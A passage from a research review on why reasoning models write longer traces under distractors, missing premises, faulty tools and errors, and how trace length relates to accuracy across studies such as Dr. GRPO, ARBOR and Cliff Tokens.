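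The difference between the two tests matters because when a model chooses its own length, it may write a long response because it is already confused. Length could then be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. DeepSeek-R1's results fit this explanation, since requesting more reasoning did it no harm. For Claude Opus 4, however, the extra reasoning seems to have contributed to the failure. Gema and colleagues found that models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use every piece of information in the prompt.

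### Questions that have no answer

Leaving out information can also lengthen reasoning. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from each of 582 grade-school problems. The right response is to point out that something is missing. This table shows the average response length and how often the models pointed out the omission.

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Recognized as unanswerable in the answer (%) |
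|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (non-reasoning) | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 246 | 219 | 44.0 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |

The reasoning models wrote 2.4 to 4.4 times as much when a number was missing, and all except o1 noticed the omission less often than the two non-reasoning models did. When the whole prompt was "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

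The models' traces usually did include doubts about whether the question could be answered. Fan and colleagues split the traces into steps and used GPT-4o to find these doubts. They appeared in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, first appearing at the second step on average. Its traces had about 54 steps, so nearly all of the reasoning came after the right objection had first been raised. The later steps consisted of rereading the question, guessing what the user meant and trying out assumptions.

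Some of these failures are arguably less serious than the scores suggest. A model that states a sensible assumption and answers from it may be helpful, but the scoring requires it to decline to answer or ask for the missing number. The length of the responses is still a problem, though. DeepSeek-R1 rejected 84.3% of problems in which the question didn't match the story, such as a story about cookies followed by a question about pencils, but it still used about 2,000 tokens on average.

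*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models also identified the missing information early but kept writing.

### Faulty tools and wrong instructions

Agents get much of their information from tools, so errors can reach them without an attacker. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made one tool call go wrong in tasks such as booking travel and managing files, and counted how many more steps the agent took than in fault-free runs of the same model and task. The tests covered six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

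| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem (%) | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6 | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 | 1.85 |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8 | 0.56 |

A timeout and a wrong value added almost the same number of steps, but the agents overlooked the wrong value far more often. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong, so the real detection rate for wrong values may be even lower. A small increase in steps can mean either that an agent fixed the fault with a quick retry or that it never noticed the fault. The step counts are probably somewhat too low, because Kraishan stopped every run after 15 tool calls and 27% of runs reached that limit.

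Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested newer models on office and software tasks. They altered the user's request, the instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions by removing information, adding irrelevant information or introducing errors. All ten models did worse. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7% of its original score on one set of tasks and 12.6% on the other, and Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8% and 11.6%.

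The researchers measured the increase in token use only for Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High. Its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average after a change, but the median hardly moved, so a few very long runs account for the increase. Among the changes to tools, false descriptions added the most tokens, about 98,000 to the average successful run, and lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points. Removing a tool added about 12,000 tokens and lowered the success rate by 5 points. Xu and colleagues explain that a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error, so nothing alerts the agent. The newest models therefore still lose accuracy when their information is faulty, but how many extra tokens they use is less certain.

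*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found that a brief hint about what was wrong with the tools turned most of the agents' failures into successes. The researchers compared the hint with giving the agents more computation, and they attribute its remaining advantage over extra computation to the diagnosis it supplied. Agents with faulty tools therefore don't necessarily need more reasoning.

Average token counts can also mislead about what the tokens were for. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one of a model's parameters to imitate a memory fault. Output tokens rose by 38%, and the abstract attributes the increase to agents recovering from faulty outputs. But 96% of the additional tokens came from runs in which the model repeated a single token until it reached its limit. In the one set of tasks where the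 researchers looked for recovery, no agent recovered from this repetition.

### What the added tokens were for

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote more after a false fact because it had an error to refute. o1 wrote more when its documents contained a hidden problem because it had a second task to solve. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about incomplete problems because it was looking for a missing number. Token counts don't distinguish these causes. Measuring accuracy helps only partly, since a model can reach a correct answer both when it repairs an error and when it solves a second task.

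Comparing a misleading insertion with a harmless one of the same length in the same place helps isolate the effect of the misleading content, because added text can affect reasoning even if it contains no error and no task. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that irrelevant context shortened models' reasoning about the same problems. Qwen3-32B's reasoning briefly labelled the extra text irrelevant and then continued with the problem, with no sign of confusion. If a model uses 1,000 tokens on a question alone, 800 with a harmless passage and 1,400 with a misleading one, the misleading content adds 600 tokens, whereas a comparison with the question alone would give 400.

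The harmless version has to suit the experiment. For a hidden problem, it could be a passage of equal length with nothing to solve. For a missing premise, the researcher could remove a detail that the question doesn't need. For a faulty tool, the same call could return the correct value.

This comparison isolates the effect of the misleading content, but someone has to read the trace to learn whether the model used the tokens for repair, a second task or a fruitless search. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), the average trace grew from 2,558 words to 3,181 when the number of distracting statements rose from one to four, and 553 of the 623 added words were in sentences that mentioned a distractor. Most of the extra length therefore dealt with the distractors rather than the problem. Counting mentions is crude, however, because a sentence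 that dismisses a distractor counts the same as one that follows it. The study also found that distractors in images lowered accuracy without lengthening the trace.

Researchers can't read the full trace of a closed model, but they can vary the question and the injection separately. If the number of added tokens stays about the same whatever the user asks, as it did for o1, the model is probably working on a separate task. If the number grows with the difficulty of the user's question, the model is more likely to be redoing or rechecking its answer.

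## Length and accuracy in undisturbed traces

Even in undisturbed traces, length varies, and wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. *U-Space* (2026) pooled the traces of three models on four benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, though the two groups overlapped substantially. Whether extra length after an inserted error can also be read as a sign of a wrong answer depends on why wrong answers have longer traces.

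### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing all the correct answers on a benchmark with all the wrong ones confounds length with difficulty. Suppose a model attempts an easy question and a hard question 100 times each. It uses 1,000 tokens per attempt on the easy question and succeeds 95 times, and it uses 8,000 tokens per attempt on the hard one and succeeds 40 times. Length is unrelated to success within each question, but the average correct answer has about 3,100 tokens and the average wrong one about 7,500, because most of the failures come from the hard question.

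In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) report that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 2,907 tokens when it was right and 6,521 when it was wrong on MATH, a set of competition problems. Difficulty clearly contributes to such gaps. Another small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, solved some of the problems in all ten attempts. On these, it averaged 1,691 tokens when R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also always solved the problem, and 2,833 when R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B sometimes or always got it wrong. All of DeepScaleR-1.5B's answers to these problems were correct, so the extra length came from harder problems and not from failure.

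Sampling several answers to the same question and comparing them removes this problem. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, had two R1-Distill-Qwen models answer 150 mathematics problems ten times each. They dropped the problems on which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. On the rest, wrong answers were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for the 1.5B model and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7B model. These gaps are large, since the 7B model's overall averages on four of the five problem sources ranged from about 5,000 to 11,400 tokens.

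A few runaway traces may account for part of the gap. In one example from the 1.5B model, run with a 16,000-token budget, the text breaks down into strings of "Wait" and stray words.

The widest within-question study is by Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They collected 16 traces per question from ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. For each trace they calculated

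adjusted length = length − average length for that question

adjusted correctness = 1 or 0 − share of correct answers to that question

and then measured the correlation between the two. If a model's traces for a question average 6,000 characters and three quarters of its answers are correct, a wrong answer of 9,000 characters counts as +3,000 and −0.75. A hard question therefore no longer pulls the result in either direction just by being hard.

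In most of the models, correct answers tended to have shorter traces in both subjects. This relationship was most consistent on the harder mathematics questions. Results were mixed on the easier ones, where some of the DeepSeek models were occasionally more accurate with longer traces.

Feng and colleagues also measured how much of each trace was devoted to rereading and checking earlier work. More checking was usually associated with lower accuracy, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was associated with higher accuracy in mathematics. Neither checking nor length is therefore a reliable sign of failure across models.

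Sampling temperature could still confound this method, because most models' 16 traces came from four different temperatures. If a higher temperature makes a model both wordier and less accurate, length and errors will be correlated within a question even if they are unrelated at any given temperature. Repeating the calculation separately at each temperature would settle this.

### Where accuracy peaks

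Accuracy often rises with trace length before it falls, a pattern that a single correlation can miss. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four models attempt 150 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, three times each. They sorted each model's 450 traces by length into ten equal groups. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each group.

| Length group | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
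|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 80.0 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 71.1 | 84.4 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| 4 | 93.3 | 84.4 | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| 5 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| 6 | 84.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| 7 | 84.4 | 73.3 | 75.6 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 80.0 | 75.6 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| 9 | 62.2 | 51.1 | 66.7 | 68.9 |
| 10 (longest) | 44.4 | 24.4 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaks at 93.3% and drops to 44.4% in the group with the longest traces, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking still reaches 84.4% there. Zhai and colleagues conclude that an unusually long trace is a sign of difficulty for DeepSeek-R1 but harmless padding for Qwen3. They describe the relationship between length and accuracy for Qwen3 as essentially flat, but their own figures don't support this, since its accuracy falls from 100% in the second group to 68.9% in the ninth before recovering.

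Each group has only 45 traces, so the rise in accuracy at the short end is weak evidence. For DeepSeek-R1, the rise is from 36 correct answers to 42. The fall at the long end is much too large to be due to chance, but the groups mix easy and hard problems, and the longest traces presumably come mostly from the hard ones.

The token limit may also explain some of the contrast between a struggling model and a merely wordy one. Zhai and colleagues set it at 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's longest group averages 4,525 words, which could be close to that limit because a word in mathematical text often takes more than one token. Some of these traces may have failed because the limit cut them off. Qwen3's longest group averages 8,898 words, which can't fit into 8,192 tokens, so the limit evidently didn't apply to its whole trace.

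Su, Healey and colleagues found that accuracy rises and then falls with length even among answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty can't explain the pattern. They sampled ten answers to each question and ranked them by length. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was most accurate in its second-shortest answers on MATH and its fourth-shortest on grade-school problems. DeepScaleR-1.5B was most accurate in its shortest answers on MATH and its second-shortest on grade-school problems. For both models and both problem sets, the shortest of the ten answers was correct for more than 60% of questions. But the runs had a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers on MATH averaged over 6,000, so truncation probably steepened the decline in accuracy here too.

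There might be a best length because each extra step can introduce an error, while too few steps may leave out something the solution needs. If each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error that the model never corrects, a 20-step solution avoids such errors 82% of the time and a 100-step solution only 37%. Yi and colleagues define the optimal length for a question as the length of the shortest correct answer the model can give with more than some minimum probability. This length can't be calculated directly, so they use the length of the shortest correct answer in a sample, or the average length if none is correct.

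They then trained the two R1-Distill-Qwen models to write answers close to that length:

reward = α × correctness − β × |length − shortest correct length|

Here correctness is 1 or 0, and α and β set the balance between accuracy and length. The 7B model's answers on olympiad problems shrank from 7,762 tokens to 3,410, while its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 50.7%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, its answers shrank from 2,126 tokens to 535, and accuracy fell from 68.3% to 63.1%. On the AIME competition, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 53.3%, although that is probably a difference of only five problems. The original traces evidently contained a lot that the models didn't need. But when Yi and colleagues dropped correctness from the reward and used the shortest answer, right or wrong, as the target, training collapsed within 100 steps.

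Longer traces can also be slightly more accurate. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) scored models on how well they identified causes and effects in documents, and most scored a little higher when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.50 out of 1 in the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 in the longest. The correlations were weak, below 0.2, and statistically significant only for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1. Longer traces may help in this task because a model that searches the text for longer can find more of the causal links. In competition mathematics, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1's longest traces went with far more errors.

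### Length as a measure of uncertainty

If long traces tend to be wrong, a user could use length to estimate how far to trust an answer, with no extra computation. Devic, Peale and colleagues tested this in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025), using six reasoning models and ten sets of questions, mostly about general knowledge, science and medicine. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a shorter trace than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means that length predicts no better than chance. For OpenThinker2-32B, this measure averaged 72.8% and ranged from 61.6% to 81.0%. Across the models, length worked about as well as asking the model how confident it was, and for the 32B models, combining the two was the best method in 110 of 120 comparisons.

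These comparisons are between different questions, so length could just reflect difficulty. To check, Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 mathematics questions by the difficulty level GPT-4o had assigned. Within each level, length still predicted correctness better than chance. Comparing several answers to the same question would give stronger evidence, because questions that GPT-4o rates as equally hard may not be equally hard for the model being tested.

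They also concluded that length becomes informative only after reasoning training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes this. He ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on and off, so the parameters stayed the same, and added four other models. On MATH-500, length separated correct from wrong answers 87.2% of the time on average with reasoning and 87.8% without. The best result came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training.

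Althoubi attributes the difference to answer format. Length scored between 75.7% and 96.5% on mathematics problems with open answers, and between 52.1% and 79.8% on multiple-choice questions. Lengths vary more on open mathematics problems because those problems vary more in difficulty. This explanation fits both studies, but it implies that much of the signal in his highest scores is probably difficulty. For every model, length scored 8 to 22 points lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a different signal, also describes length as inconsistent across models.

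The two studies also interpret words of doubt differently. Devic and colleagues found that counting words such as "maybe" and "wait", where a model's next token is especially uncertain, predicts errors about as well as length does. They suggest that these words are a main reason why length predicts errors. Althoubi argues instead that the counts work because longer traces contain more of every word. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count scored 80.7% by itself but 47.4%, slightly worse than chance, after he removed the part that length explains. Von Recum and colleagues largely avoid this problem by reporting the share of sentences that express doubt rather than the number.

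### Why wrong answers are longer

Difficulty explains much of the gap in length between questions but none of the gap between answers to the same question. Three main explanations remain, and all could be partly right: a model keeps writing when it is failing to solve the problem, early mistakes cause errors in later reasoning, or training makes wrong answers long.

Extra length can be a symptom of a model's difficulty, as distractor tests by Gema and colleagues suggest for DeepSeek-R1. But it can also cause errors. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing reasoning models to continue past their natural stopping point lowered their accuracy.

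Feng and colleagues tested whether early mistakes mislead later reasoning. They first had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps in abandoned attempts, so a trace with four such steps out of 16 scores 0.25. A lower fraction was associated with correct answers in all ten models and both subjects, whereas length was not consistently associated with them.

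The researchers then generated 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and selected the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. This beat a random choice by about 5 to 13%. Selecting the shortest answer also helped most models, though by less, and it didn't help GPT-OSS-120B. Choosing among finished answers would work just as well if abandoned steps were only a sign that the model was struggling, so the experiment isn't the causal evidence that Feng and colleagues take it to be.

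Their second test is stronger because it changes the trace. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, cut each one just after an abandoned attempt, and let the model continue eight times. They compared these continuations with ones generated after removing the attempt or replacing it with a short summary. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

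| Model and attempt | Attempt kept | Attempt removed | Attempt summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing the attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points, although the models had already given up on it. Feng and colleagues conclude that models don't fully "unsee" their mistakes.

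However, this test doesn't isolate the effect of the mistake, because removing the failed attempt also means continuing from an earlier point in a trace that is known to have failed. That alone might help, whatever the removed text contained. Removing an equally long passage that was not a failed attempt would show how much of the gain is due to the mistake. Even with the attempt gone, 64 to 76% of the continuations failed, so the attempt can't have been the only problem.

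### How training can reward long wrong answers

The third explanation comes from the arithmetic of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out a bias in what happens next. Leaving out terms that limit the size of each update, the calculation is

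advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

weight of each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

A positive weight makes the model more likely to write that token again in the same context, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

If two of the four answers in a group are correct, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. This advantage is divided by the answer's length, which gives each token a weight of −0.001 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.0001 in one of 10,000. Training therefore discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, it encourages the tokens of short ones the most. Over many updates, the model can learn to write longer answers when it is wrong than when it is right.

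*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this account. Models that learned from both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than models that learned only from correct ones.

Liu and colleagues propose a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes both divisions. In the example, every token of a wrong answer then has a weight of −0.5, however long the answer is. In practice they divide by the same constant for every answer, such as the token limit. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method, GRPO kept lengthening the answers even after the gains in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO largely stopped this growth and made wrong answers on test problems substantially shorter, while maintaining accuracy. They also found the same division by length, and so the same bias, in five open-source implementations of an older method, PPO.

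Correcting the bias narrows the gap in trace length between right and wrong answers but doesn't close it. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both methods and compared trace lengths on trivia questions.

| Training method | Mean length, correct (characters) | Mean length, wrong | Median length, correct | Median length, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 795 | 2,846 | 631 | 836 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1,003 | 1,314 | 921 | 1,093 |

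With GRPO, the average wrong trace was 3.6 times as long as the average correct one, but the ratio of the medians was only 1.3, so a small number of very long wrong traces produced most of the difference in averages. With Dr. GRPO, which is designed to remove GRPO's length bias, the ratio was 1.3 for averages and 1.2 for medians. Removing the bias eliminated most of the difference in averages in this experiment, although, as Devic and colleagues emphasize, length was still associated with accuracy.

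Results from other models also suggest that the bias isn't the whole cause. Skywork-OR1-32B, whose developers left out the division by length, still produces longer traces when it is wrong. OpenThinker2-32B was trained to imitate finished traces, with no penalty for its own wrong answers, yet length predicts its errors well. It may have picked up this pattern from the model it imitated. Imitation is a less likely explanation for Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training.

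Zhai and colleagues argue more broadly that any reward that ignores length encourages endless reasoning. In their mathematical model, a solution needs K successful steps and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. Extra attempts aren't penalized, so they conclude that no strategy with a finite average length can be optimal. The proof has a gap, because a model that stops as soon as it has made K successful steps is always right and needs K/p attempts on average, which is 10 if K is 5 and p is one half. The conclusion holds only if the model can't tell when it has made enough successful steps. The corrected argument supports a narrower but plausible claim, that training without a length penalty gives a model a reason to continue only when it is unsure.

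### From natural traces to edited ones

Longer undisturbed traces tend to be less accurate, but this pattern often didn't hold in the main experiment. False facts lengthened R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged, and paraphrasing shortened them while causing errors. A user who had learned from undisturbed traces to distrust long answers would have suspected the wrong ones. In undisturbed traces, whatever makes a model write more may also make it fail, whereas an inserted false statement adds a reason to write more to a trace that was otherwise going well.

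The problems differ too, because the main experiment used only problems that every model had solved. Within-question studies leave out questions that a model always gets right, since these have no wrong answers to compare, and Feng and colleagues found the least consistent relationship between length and accuracy on the easier questions. The correlation in undisturbed traces is therefore least informative about the kind of problem that the main experiment used.

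Removing a mistake doesn't show what adding one would do. Feng and colleagues started from failed traces and removed whole attempts written by the model itself. The main experiment started from successful traces and added a single step or statement from another model. Both results can be true, because a model's own long failed attempt may mislead it even if it easily rejects a single inserted sentence. Feng and colleagues don't report how long the continuations were, so their test doesn't show whether the mistakes also made the model use more tokens.

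Natural traces are useful for correcting the bias that comes from comparing new traces only with correct originals. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the gap in length between right and wrong answers is 5,910 tokens, so a 3% failure rate would account for about 177 tokens of apparent increase. The correction has to be specific to each model because this gap varies so much between models.

Von Recum and colleagues could also measure the relationship between length and accuracy directly in edited traces by applying Feng and colleagues' method to the eight continuations of each trace. If longer continuations after a false fact were more often correct, the extra tokens would probably reflect useful checking. If they were more often wrong, greater length would be a sign of a wrong answer in edited traces too.

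## Which errors cost tokens and which cost correct answers

Comparing whole traces can't show which mistake the extra text belongs to. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed individual mistakes through the traces of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The mistakes that took up the most text were mostly different from those associated with wrong answers.

### How ARBOR follows a trace

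The ARBOR method labels each step of a trace by its effect on the solution so far. Li and colleagues applied it to 11,718 traces from three kinds of puzzle: logic grids about who lives in which house (ZebraLogic), combining four numbers to make 24 (the 24 Game), and planning moves such as stacking blocks (PlanBench). In all three, a program can check whether a partial solution can still lead to a correct answer.

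Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, labels each step (roughly a sentence) with one of seven operations: deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking a result, rejecting something, committing to an answer, restating a result, or making a remark without content. It also records what the step is about in a fixed format, so "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" count as the same result.

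An ordinary program then builds a tree from these steps. It attaches each result to the one it depends on and starts a new branch for each hypothesis. It uses fixed rules to compare every new step with the tree and mark failures. For example, rejecting a branch is a failure only if a correct solution was still reachable in it. Searching for words such as "alternatively" can't show whether one was. In half of the changes of direction that such words marked, the model abandoned a branch that could no longer succeed.

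Li and colleagues measure each kind of failure in three ways:

self cost = tokens in the failing steps / all tokens

extended cost = tokens in the part of the trace that the failure opens / tokens in that trace

odds ratio = odds of a wrong answer with the failure / odds without it, for traces of equal length on the same task

The extended cost is a median over all failures of one kind. For an invalid derivation, it covers the later steps built on the invalid result. For a wrongly rejected branch, it covers everything the model writes until it returns to that branch or the trace ends.

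Odds are the number of wrong answers per right answer. If 20% of comparable traces without a certain failure end in a wrong answer, the odds are 0.25. An odds ratio of 2.90 raises them to 0.725, so 42% of the traces with the failure end in a wrong answer.

### What each failure costs

The table gives the results for seven of the eleven kinds of failure.

| Failure | Self cost (%) | Extended cost (%) | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
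|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a workable branch for a false reason | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.87 |
| Abandoning a workable branch | 0.3 | 20.8 | 1.07 |
| Deriving a known result again | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Checking an unchanged result again | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Deriving something that earlier results rule out | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.90 |
| Recording the wrong outcome of a check | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.70 |
| Committing to an unsupported answer | 0.04 | 4.9 | 10.12 |

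After wrongly rejecting a workable branch, the model typically spent more than a third of the trace elsewhere, but its odds of a wrong answer were no higher than in comparable traces. This doesn't mean that it usually recovered, since most of these traces came from PlanBench, where most attempts ended in a wrong plan. Invalid derivations took up little of the trace but nearly tripled the odds of a wrong answer.

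The tenfold odds linking unsupported answers to wrong ones come largely from the definition, because the rule marks a commitment as a failure when its answer fails the test for correctness. Counting only commitments that the model made mid-trace and later revised lowers the odds ratio to 2.11.

Invalid derivations are better evidence because they don't make the final answer wrong by definition. Problem difficulty doesn't explain their link to wrong answers, since the odds ratio was even higher, at 4.57, among the 785 problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. In the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers depended on an invalid derivation, compared with 1% of right ones.

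Repeated checks were associated with correct answers but may not have caused them. They changed the recorded outcome in fewer than 5% of cases, and a model that has already found a correct solution has more to recheck. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) likewise found that about 85 to 95% of rechecks merely confirmed the earlier reasoning, and *First Try Matters* (2025) found that models seldom overturn their first candidate answer. If a model writes more after an error because it checks more, much of the extra text may not correct anything.

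### How an unnoticed error leaves length unchanged

In one ZebraLogic trace, the model detects a conflict at one point and misses the same conflict at another. It is testing possible houses for Carol, who must live next to Bob. At step 778, it puts Carol in house 4 and therefore Bob in house 5. At step 784, it identifies that clue 5 rules this out. Two steps later, it abandons the case and has to start another.

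In the new case, Carol is in house 6. At step 788, the model again concludes that Bob must be in house 5, only four steps after recalling the clue that rules this out. This time it checks clue 13 instead of rereading clue 5, finds no conflict and continues with Bob in house 5. The trace ends at step 803 with the error uncorrected.

If the model had detected the second conflict, it would have had to reject this case too and look for another arrangement, which would have made the trace longer. It missed the conflict, so it wrote no "Wait", did not recheck earlier steps and tried no alternative. Measured by extra tokens, this error would appear to have almost no effect.

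Most invalid derivations went unnoticed in this way. The table shows what happened to them, in percent.

| Task | Never checked | First check missed the error | First check caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 59.1 | 36.2 | 4.7 |
| 24 Game | 44.2 | 31.7 | 24.1 |
| PlanBench | 40.0 | 29.1 | 30.8 |

In the main experiment, by contrast, inserted wrong steps made traces somewhat longer but hardly affected accuracy, so the models must usually have detected the errors or worked around them. The two studies used different models and problems, which may explain the different results, but models may also detect another model's errors more easily than their own.

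### Limits of the step-by-step figures

The extended costs of different failures aren't directly comparable. The model returned to a wrongly rejected branch in only 5% of cases, so the count for a wrong rejection nearly always runs to the end of the trace and includes any work that went on to solve the problem. A rejection 60% of the way through such a trace automatically has an extended cost of 40%. For an invalid derivation, only the steps built on it count. But 38% of invalid derivations and 39% of wrong rejections occurred in the last third of a trace, so counting both to the end would probably give similar figures. Li and colleagues note that the extended cost doesn't establish that the failure caused what followed.

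The odds ratios have a different limitation, because they compare traces of equal length and leave out truncated ones. If a wrong rejection lengthens the trace, and the longer trace is then more likely to end in a wrong answer or reach the token limit, the odds ratios don't include that harm.

Length and task alone separate wrong traces from right ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86 (0.5 is no better than chance). Devic and colleagues used the same measure to test how well length predicts errors. Most of the 0.86 comes from the task, which gives 0.84 by itself. Qwen3-8B solved 78% of the 24 Game problems but only 26% of the PlanBench ones. Within a single task, length scores between 0.74 and 0.80. Combining the task with the frequency of each kind of failure, without length, gives 0.95.

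The labels are also imperfect. Four language-model researchers reviewed a sample and confirmed 78% of the flagged unsupported deductions, a group that includes invalid derivations, but only 32% of the flagged premature switches. Reviewers often can't tell from the text alone whether an abandoned branch could have worked, so some of these disagreements may be their errors. The program's verdict can also be wrong, because it relies on the first model to label the steps correctly. The sample contained only 11 wrong rejections and wrong check outcomes combined, so the review hardly tests the 37.5% figure.

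All the traces come from one model family, Qwen3, working on puzzles in which a program can judge every branch. The errors arose naturally, with no control runs for comparison, so the figures describe what accompanies a failure, not what the failure causes.

### Finding the harmful step by resampling

Resampling can locate harmful steps without anyone having to define an error. Ko, Lee and colleagues (*Cliff Tokens*, 2026) cut traces after every token, sampled 64 continuations from each point and looked for sudden drops in the share that reached the correct answer. They tested seven models on mathematics problems and ran the Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode, so the texts are shorter than typical reasoning traces.

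In one solution, Llama-3.1-8B was factoring 1,092 into primes and wrote a second 7 where the correct factor was 3. Most continuations from that point failed. To test the effect of such tokens, Ko and colleagues resampled wrong solutions from just before and just after the first sharp drop in the chance of a correct answer. On one set of grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60% of the time from just before the drop and 23% from just after.

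Of the traces with at least one sharp drop in the chance of success, 32.4% still ended in the right answer. A drop also need not coincide with the visible mistake. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and later from 44% to 16% at another, but neither was the token at which the model miscalculated a number. The chance rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began correcting the arithmetic.

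If researchers also recorded the lengths of the same continuations, they could tell which tokens lower the success rate without adding length and which add length without changing the success rate. The obstacle is computing time. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours on data-center chips for 230 problems.

### Repairing an error or starting again

Models can solve fewer problems when they try to repair a failed answer than when they start again, even if they are shown the error. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) gave models difficult theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. After a failed proof, a model either saw that proof with the checker's error message or tried again from scratch. In four attempts, Qwen3.6-27B solved 40 of 167 problems by repair and 45 by starting again. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 12 of 137 by repair and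 34 by starting again.

The failed proof itself seems to be the problem. Qwen3.6-27B solved 18 problems when given its own failed proof without the error message, compared with 42 when given a failed proof of a different theorem. When given its own failed proof, it copied that proof exactly in 16.6% of its attempts.

Repair also used far more tokens, mostly in the prompts that the models read. In a longer test with up to 64 attempts, repair prompts for Qwen3.6-27B averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt, because they included earlier failures. With the same total number of tokens, repair had no advantage for either model. When Li and Li counted only written tokens, repair by Qwen3.6-27B did about as well as starting again at a budget of 20,000. Length change also counts only written tokens, so it would miss most of the extra tokens that repair used.

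Thinking mode was off for Qwen3.6-27B, and all the repairs took place between attempts, so the study doesn't measure how many tokens it takes to correct an error inside a reasoning trace. It does suggest comparing the tokens needed for such a correction with the tokens needed to start again. If a model needs 4,000 tokens to recover from an error and 3,000 to solve the problem from the beginning, it would use fewer tokens by deleting the trace and starting again.

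### Where the tokens go in code generation

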